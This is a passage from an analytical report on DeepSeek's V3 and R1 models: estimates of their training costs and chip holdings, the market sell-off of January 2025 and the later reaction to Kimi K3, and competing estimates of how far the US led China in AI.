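*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) later used a different method and came close to DeepSeek's count of GPU-hours. It started from the Chinchilla rule of thumb, that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For V3's 671 billion parameters, this gives 13.4 trillion tokens, near the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported. The paper then estimated 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, a tenth below the reported number. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, mostly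 because it priced chip time at less than $1.20 an hour. The agreement on hours is some reassurance, although applying the rule to all of V3's parameters is debatable because each token uses only a few of them.

### The extra cost of R1

In January 2025 Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of R1's RL from the details in the first version of the paper. It assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, and an average answer of 4,000 tokens. That makes about 2.1 trillion tokens. Writing each token takes about 4 FLOP per active parameter, twice the usual number, because V3's compressed memory requires extra arithmetic. Learning from the token takes another 4. The total is

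8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

or a little under a fifth of V3's pretraining. If the chips ran as efficiently as they had in pretraining, this would cost about $1 million. Epoch AI compared the result with DeepSeek's own prices for V3's output. Two trillion tokens would have cost a customer $2.2 million at the full price and $600,000 at the discounted one, so $1 million looked reasonable.

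The main uncertainty was the batch size, meaning the number of questions and answers in each step. The paper did not give it, so Epoch AI used the one from DeepSeek's earlier work and warned that half as many questions would halve the cost. R1's later round of RL might also have cost as much as the first, which would double the total. Epoch AI estimated $1 million, which it considered equally likely to be too high or too low. It treated the cost of fine-tuning on 800,000 examples as negligible because they contained only a few billion tokens.

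Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek deliberately left out of the paper how much computation the RL took. They said RL on this scale takes so much that publishing the figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than its public account suggested.

DeepSeek published R1's training cost in September 2025, when the peer-reviewed version of its paper appeared in *Nature*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper includes a cost table and the batch size that Epoch AI had been missing. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours and cost $10,000. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same number of chips, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and cost $82,000. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000, again at $2 an hour.

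The $294,000 covers only the training that turned V3-Base into R1, and excludes the $5.3 million spent on pretraining V3-Base. It also excludes preliminary experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, which DeepSeek mentions but does not give a cost for. Quoting $294,000 as the whole cost of R1 is therefore a mistake, as it was in January to leave out the cost of R1's own training.

The disclosure is evidence against Patel and colleagues' explanation for the missing number. R1's training needed a quarter as many chips as V3's, and DeepSeek had already disclosed the larger cluster. One could still object that DeepSeek chose what to count, since nobody outside the company has audited the hours.

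Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times too high, even though two of its errors partly offset each other. It assumed that each training step used 65,536 answers, but DeepSeek used 512. Over the whole R1-Zero run, the model wrote about 5 million answers to train on, roughly a hundredth of the number in Epoch AI's calculation. Yet the run cost a fifth of the estimate, so each answer cost about 20 times as much as Epoch AI had assumed.

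Longer answers explain part of this, since DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer and later 65,536. The rest is probably poor use of the chips, because in RL many of them can sit idle while the longest answers finish. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the computation would have used only about 2% of the chips' capacity. Epoch AI had considered even 5% unrealistically low. Epoch AI's two large errors partly cancelled out.

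### What the whole company had spent

On 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues instead estimated how much computing equipment DeepSeek and High-Flyer had between them. They believed the two companies had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, and they corrected reports that gave the figure as 50,000 H100s. By their estimate, about 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. The remaining 30,000 or so would be mainly the weaker H20s, of which DeepSeek had more on order. The companies kept the chips in several places and used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research and training.

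They put the cost of all the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Some press reports give $1.3 billion for the servers.

Outsiders cannot properly check these figures because they come from a model of chip supply that SemiAnalysis sells to clients, and the public article shows neither the calculation nor the sources behind the count. Patel and colleagues were "confident" only that hardware spending was well above $500 million, and their estimate for the servers was more than three times that amount.

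Nvidia disputed part of the count, telling Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. If that is right, the estimate of 50,000 chips falls by a fifth. DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1 list H800s and A100s as the chips it used but give no total for the company. How DeepSeek obtained its chips is a separate dispute.

A later figure also suggests that the estimate was too high. In July 2026, a transcript leaked of a May meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), the version on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, an order of magnitude below the leading US level. *DeepSeek: 1 NVIDIA GB300 GPU = 4 Huawei Ascend 950 GPUs* (2026), a summary on a Serbian news site, specifies H100s and adds that most of this capacity had arrived in the previous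 month or two. If so, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s in early 2026. The H100s and H800s in Patel and colleagues' estimate would alone have equalled 20,000 H100s a year earlier, because the two chips calculate equally fast.

The transcript is weak evidence. Huxiu warns that software transcribed the recording and that some of the numbers may be wrong. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) says that DeepSeek did not confirm it, but *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li and Wen, 2026) reports that institutional investors in DeepSeek told a Chinese business daily the content was genuine. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a second round of fundraising, partly because online reports of the remarks frustrated Liang. That suggests the leak was real, though a fake might have frustrated him as much. The two counts may also differ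 because Patel and colleagues included chips that High-Flyer used for trading.

Even the lower count implies a well-funded company. At the price implied by Patel and colleagues' figures, 10,000 chips with their servers would have cost about $300 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes Liang as saying in 2024 that money was never DeepSeek's problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were.

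### Whether DeepSeek lied

The evidence does not support the charge that DeepSeek lied about V3's training cost. The chip hours it reported fit V3's published design and are reasonable according to two outside calculations, and DeepSeek listed the main exclusions beside the total. Epoch AI found no sign of underreporting. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure wrong as a total cost, but accepted that it covered the chip time for pretraining.

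The estimate of 50,000 chips is compatible with the V3 figure, although people sometimes cite it as proof that the figure was false. A run on 2,048 chips would have used about 4% of them for two months. AI companies commonly have many more chips than they use for any single run, because they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. If the estimate is right, it indicates how much DeepSeek could have spent on research before V3, a cost the company had openly left out of its figure.

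DeepSeek could still have hidden other costs, because outsiders cannot see how many runs failed, how much computation went into producing training data, or whether the company trained other large models that it never released. DeepSeek has never published a figure for these costs, which could be many times the $5.6 million without making that figure false.

### Whether US companies spent billions on the same thing

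The claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost US companies billions compares one training run with the budgets of whole companies. Estimates for single US runs are much lower. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, puts GPT-4's training at between $50 million and $100 million, and Patel and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in the tens of millions. These figures may not cover the same items as DeepSeek's, but they suggest that the US runs cost about ten times as much, perhaps somewhat more for GPT-4, and don't support a ratio of several hundred to one.

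V3 can be compared more directly with Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published that model's GPU-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times V3's total, for a model that performed no better. At DeepSeek's assumed $2 an hour, those hours would cost about $62 million. Most of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. The Llama model uses all its parameters for every token and needs 2,448 billion FLOP per token in training, by Zhao and colleagues' figures, almost ten times as many as V3.

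V3 was therefore more efficient to train than the best-documented large US model, which Meta had released only five months earlier. The saving over GPT-4 is less surprising, because there had been more time for training methods to improve. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year, and Amodei put the rate higher. At the fourfold rate, a training cost of $50 million to $100 million would have dropped to between about $4 million and $9 million in the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3. V3's cost is within that range, although V3 was also the better model.

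US companies spent the billions they raised on research, staff, data, failed experiments and the computers to serve customers. Patel and colleagues point out that Anthropic would not have needed billions from investors if training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been its only large expense. The comparable figure for DeepSeek is its spending as a company, which by January 2025 was probably in the hundreds of millions of dollars and possibly above $2 billion. DeepSeek has since raised money on the same scale as its US rivals did then. Fortune reports that its first outside funding round brought in $7 billion in June 2026, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes a round of nearly $16 billion.

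## The fall in technology shares on 27 January 2025

DeepSeek published the V3 training cost that later alarmed investors in late December 2024, a month before the sell-off. It released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, a public holiday when US exchanges were closed. Zhao (2025) found in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* that US Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the release date and kept climbing until 28 January. On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app on Apple's US chart, and the sell-off came the next day.

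Nvidia's shares closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*, and at $118.58 on Monday, a fall of 17%. A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore put the loss in market value at $589 billion. The previous one-day record for any US company was about $279 billion, which Nvidia lost in September 2024.

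Broadcom, the other large US chipmaker to have gained from AI, also fell 17%, losing $200 billion in market value, and the cloud and software company Oracle fell 14%, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The European chip-equipment makers ASML, BE Semiconductor and ASM International fell between 7% and 12% (Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption*).

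The losses extended to companies that make no chips. Deutsche Bank reported that utilities slumped and European energy shares fell 2.4%, as investors reconsidered how many data centres the industry would build and how much electricity they would use. Shares in banks and luxury goods companies rose slightly the same day. Investors were therefore selling shares in companies that stood to gain from AI spending, and had not lost confidence in the stock market generally.

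### Why investors expected lower demand for chips

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a study by an economist at Italy's central bank, attributes the fall to DeepSeek's claims about efficiency more than to R1's capability. The reasoning had four steps:

1. DeepSeek had come close to o1 with a model that took little computation to train and cost little to use.
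2. Other developers would adopt its methods, and would then need less computation for any given level of capability.
3. They would buy fewer chips than they had planned, and build fewer data centres.
4. Nvidia would sell fewer chips, perhaps at lower prices, and earn less. Since a share price depends on expected profits, it should fall at once.

Nvidia's shares were vulnerable to this argument because investors were already paying for years of further growth, after rises of 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024. Even so, professional opinion varied widely. CNBC's *DeepSeek's hardware spend could be as high as $500 million* quotes analysts at the research firm Bernstein, who wrote that the "occasionally hysterical" reactions ranged from mild interest to predictions that the AI infrastructure business was finished.

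If investors believed that AI was becoming cheaper, companies that use it should have gained while its suppliers lost. Zhao tested this with an event study of share returns from 21 to 28 January. The study measured each share's abnormal return, which is the difference between its actual return and the return that a standard model predicts from movements in the wider market. Zhao counted terms related to generative AI in US companies' earnings calls from 2023 and 2024, and compared companies that had used them with companies that had not.

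The companies that had discussed generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those that had not, worth roughly $200 billion across 733 companies. AI developers and their hardware suppliers, which Zhao analysed separately, had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), another event study, also found a significant negative reaction in US chip shares. Donald Trump took office on the day of R1's release, so Zhao repeated the test with terms about tariffs and the election in place of AI terms, and found no significant effect. The gains lasted through the following month, which suggests they did not come from a brief burst of excitement.

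### The Jevons reply

The third step is the weak point in the investors' argument, because it assumes that demand for AI is more or less fixed. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor rejected that assumption on the day of the fall. They expected progress in AI to leave the industry "wanting more compute, not less", and recommended buying Nvidia shares. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, cited the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power.

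Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists measure as the price elasticity of demand. Suppose 1,000 chips handle 1 million tasks a day. A new method then lets each chip handle ten times as many, and the price per task falls to a tenth.

| Elasticity of demand | Tasks per day after the price cut | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 million | 500 |
| 1.0 | 10 million | 1,000 |
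| 1.5 | 32 million | 3,200 |

If efficiency improves by a factor k and the elasticity is ε, the number of chips changes by a factor of k^(ε − 1), so demand for chips rises if ε is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The investors and their critics could therefore agree about what DeepSeek had done but disagree about Nvidia if they assumed different elasticities.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* agreed with Cantor's conclusion but argued that the coal analogy was weak support for it. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total consumption, and better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved drivers money. The essay relied instead on AI's own record, in which the computation needed for a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year while spending on computation had risen more than a thousandfold.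 That record shows that efficiency and spending can rise together, but not that greater efficiency caused the higher spending.

Epoch AI's better argument was that DeepSeek V3's main innovations, unlike methods that only make existing capabilities cheaper, should also improve the results of the largest training runs. That would give a company with 100,000 chips more reason to use all of them. Epoch AI conceded that demand can become saturated. US spending on computers grew to about 1% of the economy by 2000 and then shrank as a share, although computers kept getting cheaper. The forecast of rising demand therefore depended on AI becoming able to do much more of people's work, and anyone who expected chatbots to stay roughly as they were had good reason to sell.

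Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, later used daily differences in competing providers' prices for the same model to estimate the elasticity at just above 1. Some of that response must come from customers switching between providers, which does not increase total use, so they concluded that a Jevons effect was unlikely in the short run. Their estimate cannot capture demand from products that lower prices make viable but that take a year to build. They also found that although models equal to the best of 2023 had become roughly 1,000 times cheaper, the average price paid per token had stayed about the same because customers had largely moved to better models.

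### Chip demand after the fall

AI shares rallied on Tuesday 28 January, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*. By the end of that week, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis were reporting that H100 prices were soaring. They wrote that DeepSeek's models had already created enough demand to affect the prices of the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory. They considered the Jevons paradox overhyped but closer to reality than the idea that the industry now had too many chips.

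The largest buyers did not cut their spending plans. Microsoft had said in early January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year, and Meta had announced $60 billion to $65 billion in capital spending on the Friday before the fall. Both kept to those plans when they reported results on 29 January. Alphabet announced about $75 billion for 2025 on 4 February, and Amazon indicated about $100 billion two days later. The last two announcements are more informative because both companies had had time to consider R1.

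Nvidia's shares took until June 2025 to close above their price of 24 January. DeepSeek was only part of the reason, because in April new US tariffs hit the whole market and the government began requiring licences for the H20. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, up from about $3.5 trillion just before the January fall. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Nvidia was still the world's most valuable company in July 2026, apart from a brief spell behind Apple.

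Sales recovered faster than the share price suggests. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens at R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026, though part of that growth reflects the marketplace's own popularity. Alphabet's capital spending reached $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026)), or 60% of what it had planned for all of 2025. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tunguz quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon, who were still saying that they could not meet demand.

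The prediction that efficient models would reduce demand for chips was therefore wrong, at least over the first 18 months. Taboga calls the outcome the Jevons paradox in practice, but that description slightly overstates the evidence. Models also became far more capable during this period, and people began using them as agents for long tasks, which consume many more tokens, so demand might have grown nearly as much without DeepSeek's savings.

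### The reaction to Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best US models. Share prices fell again, and commentators compared the episode with DeepSeek's. Taboga compares the two falls, measuring each using closing prices on the first and last dates.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
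| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US-listed chip companies (SOX index) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (Chinese AI developer) | not listed | −35.1% |

The US indexes fell by almost the same amount, but different companies bore the losses. Taboga attributes this difference to price. R1 cost less than a twentieth as much per token as o1, whereas Kimi K3 was about 29% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a standard set of tests and several times as expensive as some slightly weaker models. Investors therefore learned little from Kimi K3 about how many chips AI requires, but they did learn that customers had another good supplier. This was worst for small companies selling similar models. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large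 businesses, fell by about 1%.

The comparison has limits. Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so nobody knows whether R1 would have hurt them as badly. Unlike Zhao, Taboga did not adjust the price changes for wider market movements, and July 2026 was a turbulent month. Chip shares were already falling on 7 July after results from Samsung, according to Morningstar's *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback* (2026). Renewed fighting between the United States and Iran added to the losses, and The Next Web treated Kimi K3 as one trigger among several. It also described investors' fear that the roughly $700 billion cloud companies were spending would never pay for itself, whereas in January 2025 investors had feared that those companies would buy fewer chips.

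### Share prices and the US lead

Some commentators treated the fall as evidence that the United States was losing its dominance in AI. FXStreet's *AI stocks sell off gathers pace as China threatens US dominance* (2025) suggested that US technology companies would permanently lose the extra value investors had given them for that dominance. But a share price reflects the profits that investors expect from one company, and Nvidia's profits depend on how many chips it sells worldwide. If a US developer had published V3's methods and costs, the same four-step argument would have applied to Nvidia, even though China's position would not have changed. A Chinese company that caught up by legally buying huge numbers of Nvidia chips would have narrowed the US lead while raising Nvidia's profits.

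OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, whose share prices might have been a more direct measure of the US lead, were all private in January 2025. Meta was DeepSeek's closest listed rival, since it also released open-weight models and V3 had matched its largest one with a fraction of the computation. Meta's shares rose 1.9% that day. It was also one of the biggest buyers of AI chips, so investors apparently cared more about its costs than about how it ranked among AI developers.

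Bond yields also suggest that investors were not reacting mainly to the developer's nationality. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examined long-term US government bond yields around 47 model releases, including R1's. Yields tended to fall by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and to rise by about as much around the release of open-weight ones. Among open-weight models, yield changes did not clearly differ between Chinese and other developers. This evidence is weak because the sample is small and other news also moves bond yields.

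The sell-off shows that investors had not expected such a cheap and capable model, from China or anywhere else, to attract so much attention so soon. It does not show how many months separated DeepSeek from OpenAI. Nvidia's recovery doesn't either, because the company sells more chips whenever its customers compete, whichever of them is ahead.

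## The first estimates of the US lead, January to March 2025

People had to estimate the US lead by comparing models. Between late January and the end of March 2025, their estimates ranged from a near tie to a lead of ten months. Much of the spread came from differences in which models they compared and which dates they counted from.

### The claim that the lead had gone

On Sunday 26 January, the day before the sell-off, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space in 1957. The next morning, Fortune published *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, in which Hetzner (2025) wrote that China seemed to have caught up with the United States and might be about to overtake it. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, the columnist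 Fareed Zakaria wrote that the American assumption of a safe lead in funding, chips and innovation now looked like hubris.

The United States went on to reach the Moon first after Sputnik, so the comparison fits poorly with the view that the race is lost. Andreessen's firm drew that lesson five days later. *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell 2025) describes how fear of falling behind led Washington to launch a crash programme, which took the country from laggard to winner within twelve years. Donald Trump took a similar line on 27 January, telling House Republicans that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries". He also thought cheaper AI could be a good thing, according to The Hill's *Trump*. Neither Andreessen nor Trump said how large the lead had been or how much of it remained.

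The best-argued version came from Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of large language models. In *China just redefined the global AI race*, Marcus (2025) argued that the two countries were "converging on a tie" and that China had not won or even moved ahead. Within a few weeks DeepSeek had released V3, which he considered nearly state of the art, and then R1, which he considered a competitive though "not fully adequate" alternative to o1. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had followed with a still cheaper model, and a Hong Kong laboratory had made a weaker version of R1 with even less training data. Two years earlier, nobody else had a model close to OpenAI's GPT-4. Marcus concluded that the methods were now too well understood for any company to keep a decisive advantage, and that new technical leads would last months or even weeks.

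Marcus repeated the claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much to train as earlier models, which the available estimates don't support. The larger problem with his inference is that all these releases show followers approaching models that already existed, which one would see whether the lag was six months or zero. Marcus fairly quoted a reply along these lines from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who argued that OpenAI's much larger stock of chips had let it move quickly from o1 to o3, and that DeepSeek could not immediately do the same. Marcus accepted that chips would still matter but thought Brundage underrated software.

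People who thought the United States was still ahead also believed its lead was roughly a matter of months. Marcus disagreed with them mainly about how much such a lead was worth. He expected that the first company to reach GPT-5 would gain better boilerplate text but not military genius, and that its rivals would soon have the same.

### Counting from o1 to R1

On 28 January, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, put the US lead at three to six months and said Chinese companies were catching up very fast, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He based this estimate on R1 being about as capable as o1, which had come out about four months earlier.

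This estimate measures the lag between the first US model to reach a level of capability and the first Chinese model to reach it. The lag depends on which date counts as o1's release. OpenAI released the preview and published the finished model's test results 130 days before R1, but customers got the finished model only 46 days before R1. The preview was much weaker than R1, so it is a poor starting point for comparing released products. A fair estimate of the lag is therefore four months from when OpenAI showed it could reach this level, or six and a half weeks from when it sold a model that did.

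Both figures leave out o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had announced a month before R1's release. The release showed how long DeepSeek had taken to match o1, but nobody could yet know how long a Chinese company would take to match o3.

### Amodei's argument from V3

The most detailed case that the lead was intact was Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January. He wrote it mainly to defend the chip controls, but most of the essay is about whether DeepSeek's models were surprising. He starts from three regularities in how AI develops.

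One is scaling, which means that a model improves fairly smoothly if a company spends more on training and changes nothing else. In Amodei's invented example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same spending. An improvement that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei says that leading companies regularly find small gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone were worth about 1.68x a year. By 2025 he guessed that the total, including better hardware and more efficient use of it, was about 4x a year. (Patel and colleagues had attributed a figure of 10x to him.) He argues that companies spend the savings on training more capable models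 because those models are worth so much.

AI companies occasionally change what they scale. From 2020 to 2023 they scaled pretraining, and in 2024 they added large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

Amodei considered V3 "the real innovation" and R1 much less interesting as engineering, so he used V3 to judge DeepSeek's position. He compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote, between about February and April 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December. He therefore concluded that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of US models 7 to 10 months older, at a good deal lower cost.

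Amodei's estimate of 7 to 10 months measured the time between the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the training of V3. The gap between their releases is shorter. Epoch AI dates the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 20 June 2024, about six months before V3. Anthropic released an improved version in October, only two months before V3, and DeepSeek used that one in its published comparison. Amodei's estimate could also be too low on his own assumptions. He thought V3 was still weaker than Claude, by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a factor of 2 takes another six months to make up at constant spending. He did not add those six months to his estimate or explain why he left them out.

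### Whether V3's cost was on trend

Amodei then asked whether V3 was cheaper than the usual rate of progress would predict. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold in a year, it falls threefold in about nine and a half months, so he expected a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o to be 3 to 4 times cheaper by then. V3 was worse than those models, and a model that sits lower on the curve by a factor of 2 should need only half the spending, which doubles the expected saving. At the upper end this gives

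4 × 2 = 8

and at the lower end 3 × 2 = 6. Amodei used 8. On his reasoning, a V3 that cost an eighth as much as the US models of a year earlier would be entirely normal.

DeepSeek put V3's final run at $5.576 million, and eight times that is about $45 million. V3 was therefore exactly on trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost $45 million to train. Amodei disclosed only that it had cost "a few $10M's". The conclusion changes with the amount one assumes:

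| If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost | The trend predicts for V3 | V3's reported cost was |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2.5 million | 2.2 times the prediction |
| $30 million | $3.8 million | 1.5 times the prediction |
| $45 million | $5.6 million | on trend |
| $80 million | $10 million | a little over half the prediction |

Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that", which implies that Claude cost $45 million or less, though only Anthropic can confirm this.

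The other two inputs are also judgements. Without the factor of 2 for weaker performance, the trend predicts a saving of 3 to 4 times, and a V3 that cost an eighth as much as Claude would have cost about half what the trend predicted. Amodei called the factor generous to DeepSeek, citing Claude's advantage in real-world coding and Anthropic's internal tests. DeepSeek's published results support him on coding, but they also show V3 about level with Claude on general knowledge and far ahead in competition mathematics. The comparison depends just as much on the assumed rate of 4x a year. At the 2020 paper's rate of 1.68x, a year's progress and the factor of 2 together predict a saving of about 3.4 times, and V3 would have beaten the trend if Claude had cost more than $19 million.

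Estimates of computation offer a partial check on the cost Amodei gave. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training at 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 7.9 times its estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3. At V3's cost per FLOP, Claude would have cost about $44 million to train. That matches Amodei's figure, but Epoch AI labels its Claude estimate speculative and its V3 estimate confident. Amodei's figure is also consistent with a wide range of computation, because chip prices and efficiency vary. Forty million dollars at $4 per GPU-hour, with H100s running at 30% of their 16-bit speed, would buy about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Eighty million at $2, with the chips at half their 8-bit speed, would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶. Under these assumptions, Claude would have used anywhere from 3 to more than 40 times as much computation as V3.

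The order of magnitude is better supported. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's entire spending on computing and infrastructure in 2023 at $433 million. A $45 million run in early 2024 would have equalled about a tenth of that, which is plausible, but a run costing billions would have been impossible. Anthropic told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also cost a few tens of millions of dollars and used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is consistent with Amodei's account, though it comes from the same company.

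The calculation is good enough to show that V3's low cost was not extraordinary. It is not precise enough to show whether DeepSeek was somewhat better or somewhat worse than the trend, because changing any of the inputs by a factor of 2 reverses the answer. It also doesn't measure how far DeepSeek lagged behind the leaders, since a company on the cost trend can be level with them or a year behind.

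Amodei also conceded that DeepSeek was the first company to demonstrate the expected fall in cost, and that a Chinese company had never been first before. He called this geopolitically significant, but predicted that US companies would soon do the same by their own methods. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if costs really had been falling this fast, US companies had probably been enjoying healthy profit margins, which a rival selling at cost could take away. A lead in capability may then earn much less than it used to.

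### The crossover point

R1 was a problem for Amodei's estimate because it had come close to o1 within about four months, much faster than V3 had approached Claude by his count. He attributed this speed to the state of reinforcement learning at the time.

The first increases in spending on a new method bring the largest gains. Amodei wrote that raising the RL budget from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for a huge improvement, and that every company was still spending little on this stage. Any company with a strong pretrained model could therefore afford to build a good reasoning model. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, because companies were already working to raise their RL spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. A follower would then have to spend as much. On this account, R1 matched o1 so soon because OpenAI had not yet had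 time to raise its spending beyond what DeepSeek could match.

DeepSeek later disclosed that turning V3-Base into R1 had cost $294,000, which supports the claim that the step was cheap. Patel and colleagues, writing two days after Amodei, explained DeepSeek's speed in much the same way and also expected followers to need longer in future. Their agreement gives Amodei's account some support, though they cite his views on costs elsewhere in the article and had evidently been following his reasoning.

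On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* found it strange that Amodei never mentioned R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek had trained by RL without worked examples. The team behind ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning benchmark, considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. The commenter cited this view and wondered whether the large US companies already knew the result or Amodei was playing it down. Nobody outside those companies could tell whether they knew, but if they did not, DeepSeek had done more than repeat OpenAI's work, and judging it by V3 alone would underrate its research.

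Amodei's estimate differs from Sacks's mostly because Amodei judged DeepSeek by V3 and Sacks judged it by R1. The case for V3 is that pretraining was the expensive part, and that the later RL worked because the base model was strong. But customers use the finished model, and in January 2025 the best US companies were making their fastest progress in RL. If companies were now competing on reasoning, V3 showed only how DeepSeek had done in the earlier competition over pretraining. Amodei would reply that competition on reasoning had barely begun, so early parity was weak evidence of who would lead once it became expensive. That is reasonable, but it was a forecast, and in January his only evidence for it was the analogy with pretraining.

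### Epoch AI's six months

Epoch AI, a research group that does not sell AI models, also judged DeepSeek by V3. Its best guess was that DeepSeek was around six months behind companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in software efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Epoch AI gave no calculation for this estimate. Software efficiency is a narrower measure than the quality of a company's best model, because two companies with equally good methods can produce very different models if one has ten times as many chips.

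Efficiency also had the weakest evidence, because DeepSeek had published its training hours and OpenAI and Anthropic had not. Outsiders could see how V3 performed for its cost but had to guess the cost of the US models. Epoch AI's figure is close to the interval between the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and V3, and below Amodei's range. The estimates agree fairly closely, given how rough they are.

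### Altman, Hassabis and OpenAI's letter to the White House

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered questions on Reddit on 31 January. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), he called DeepSeek's model very good and said that OpenAI would produce better ones, but that "we will maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". He meant OpenAI's lead over all its competitors, including US companies such as Google and Anthropic, so the remark is only indirect evidence about the US lead over China.

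NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work' out of China* reports that on 9 February Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, praised DeepSeek's "extremely good engineering" and said that it "changes things on a geopolitical scale", but saw no new scientific advance in it. The next day he told Bloomberg Television that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve". Sun and Mackenzie (2025), in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*, quote him as saying that Google's Gemini gave better performance for its training cost, but that Google did not talk about it much. If he was right, this supports Amodei's claim about the trend, but Google had published no training costs to check it against.

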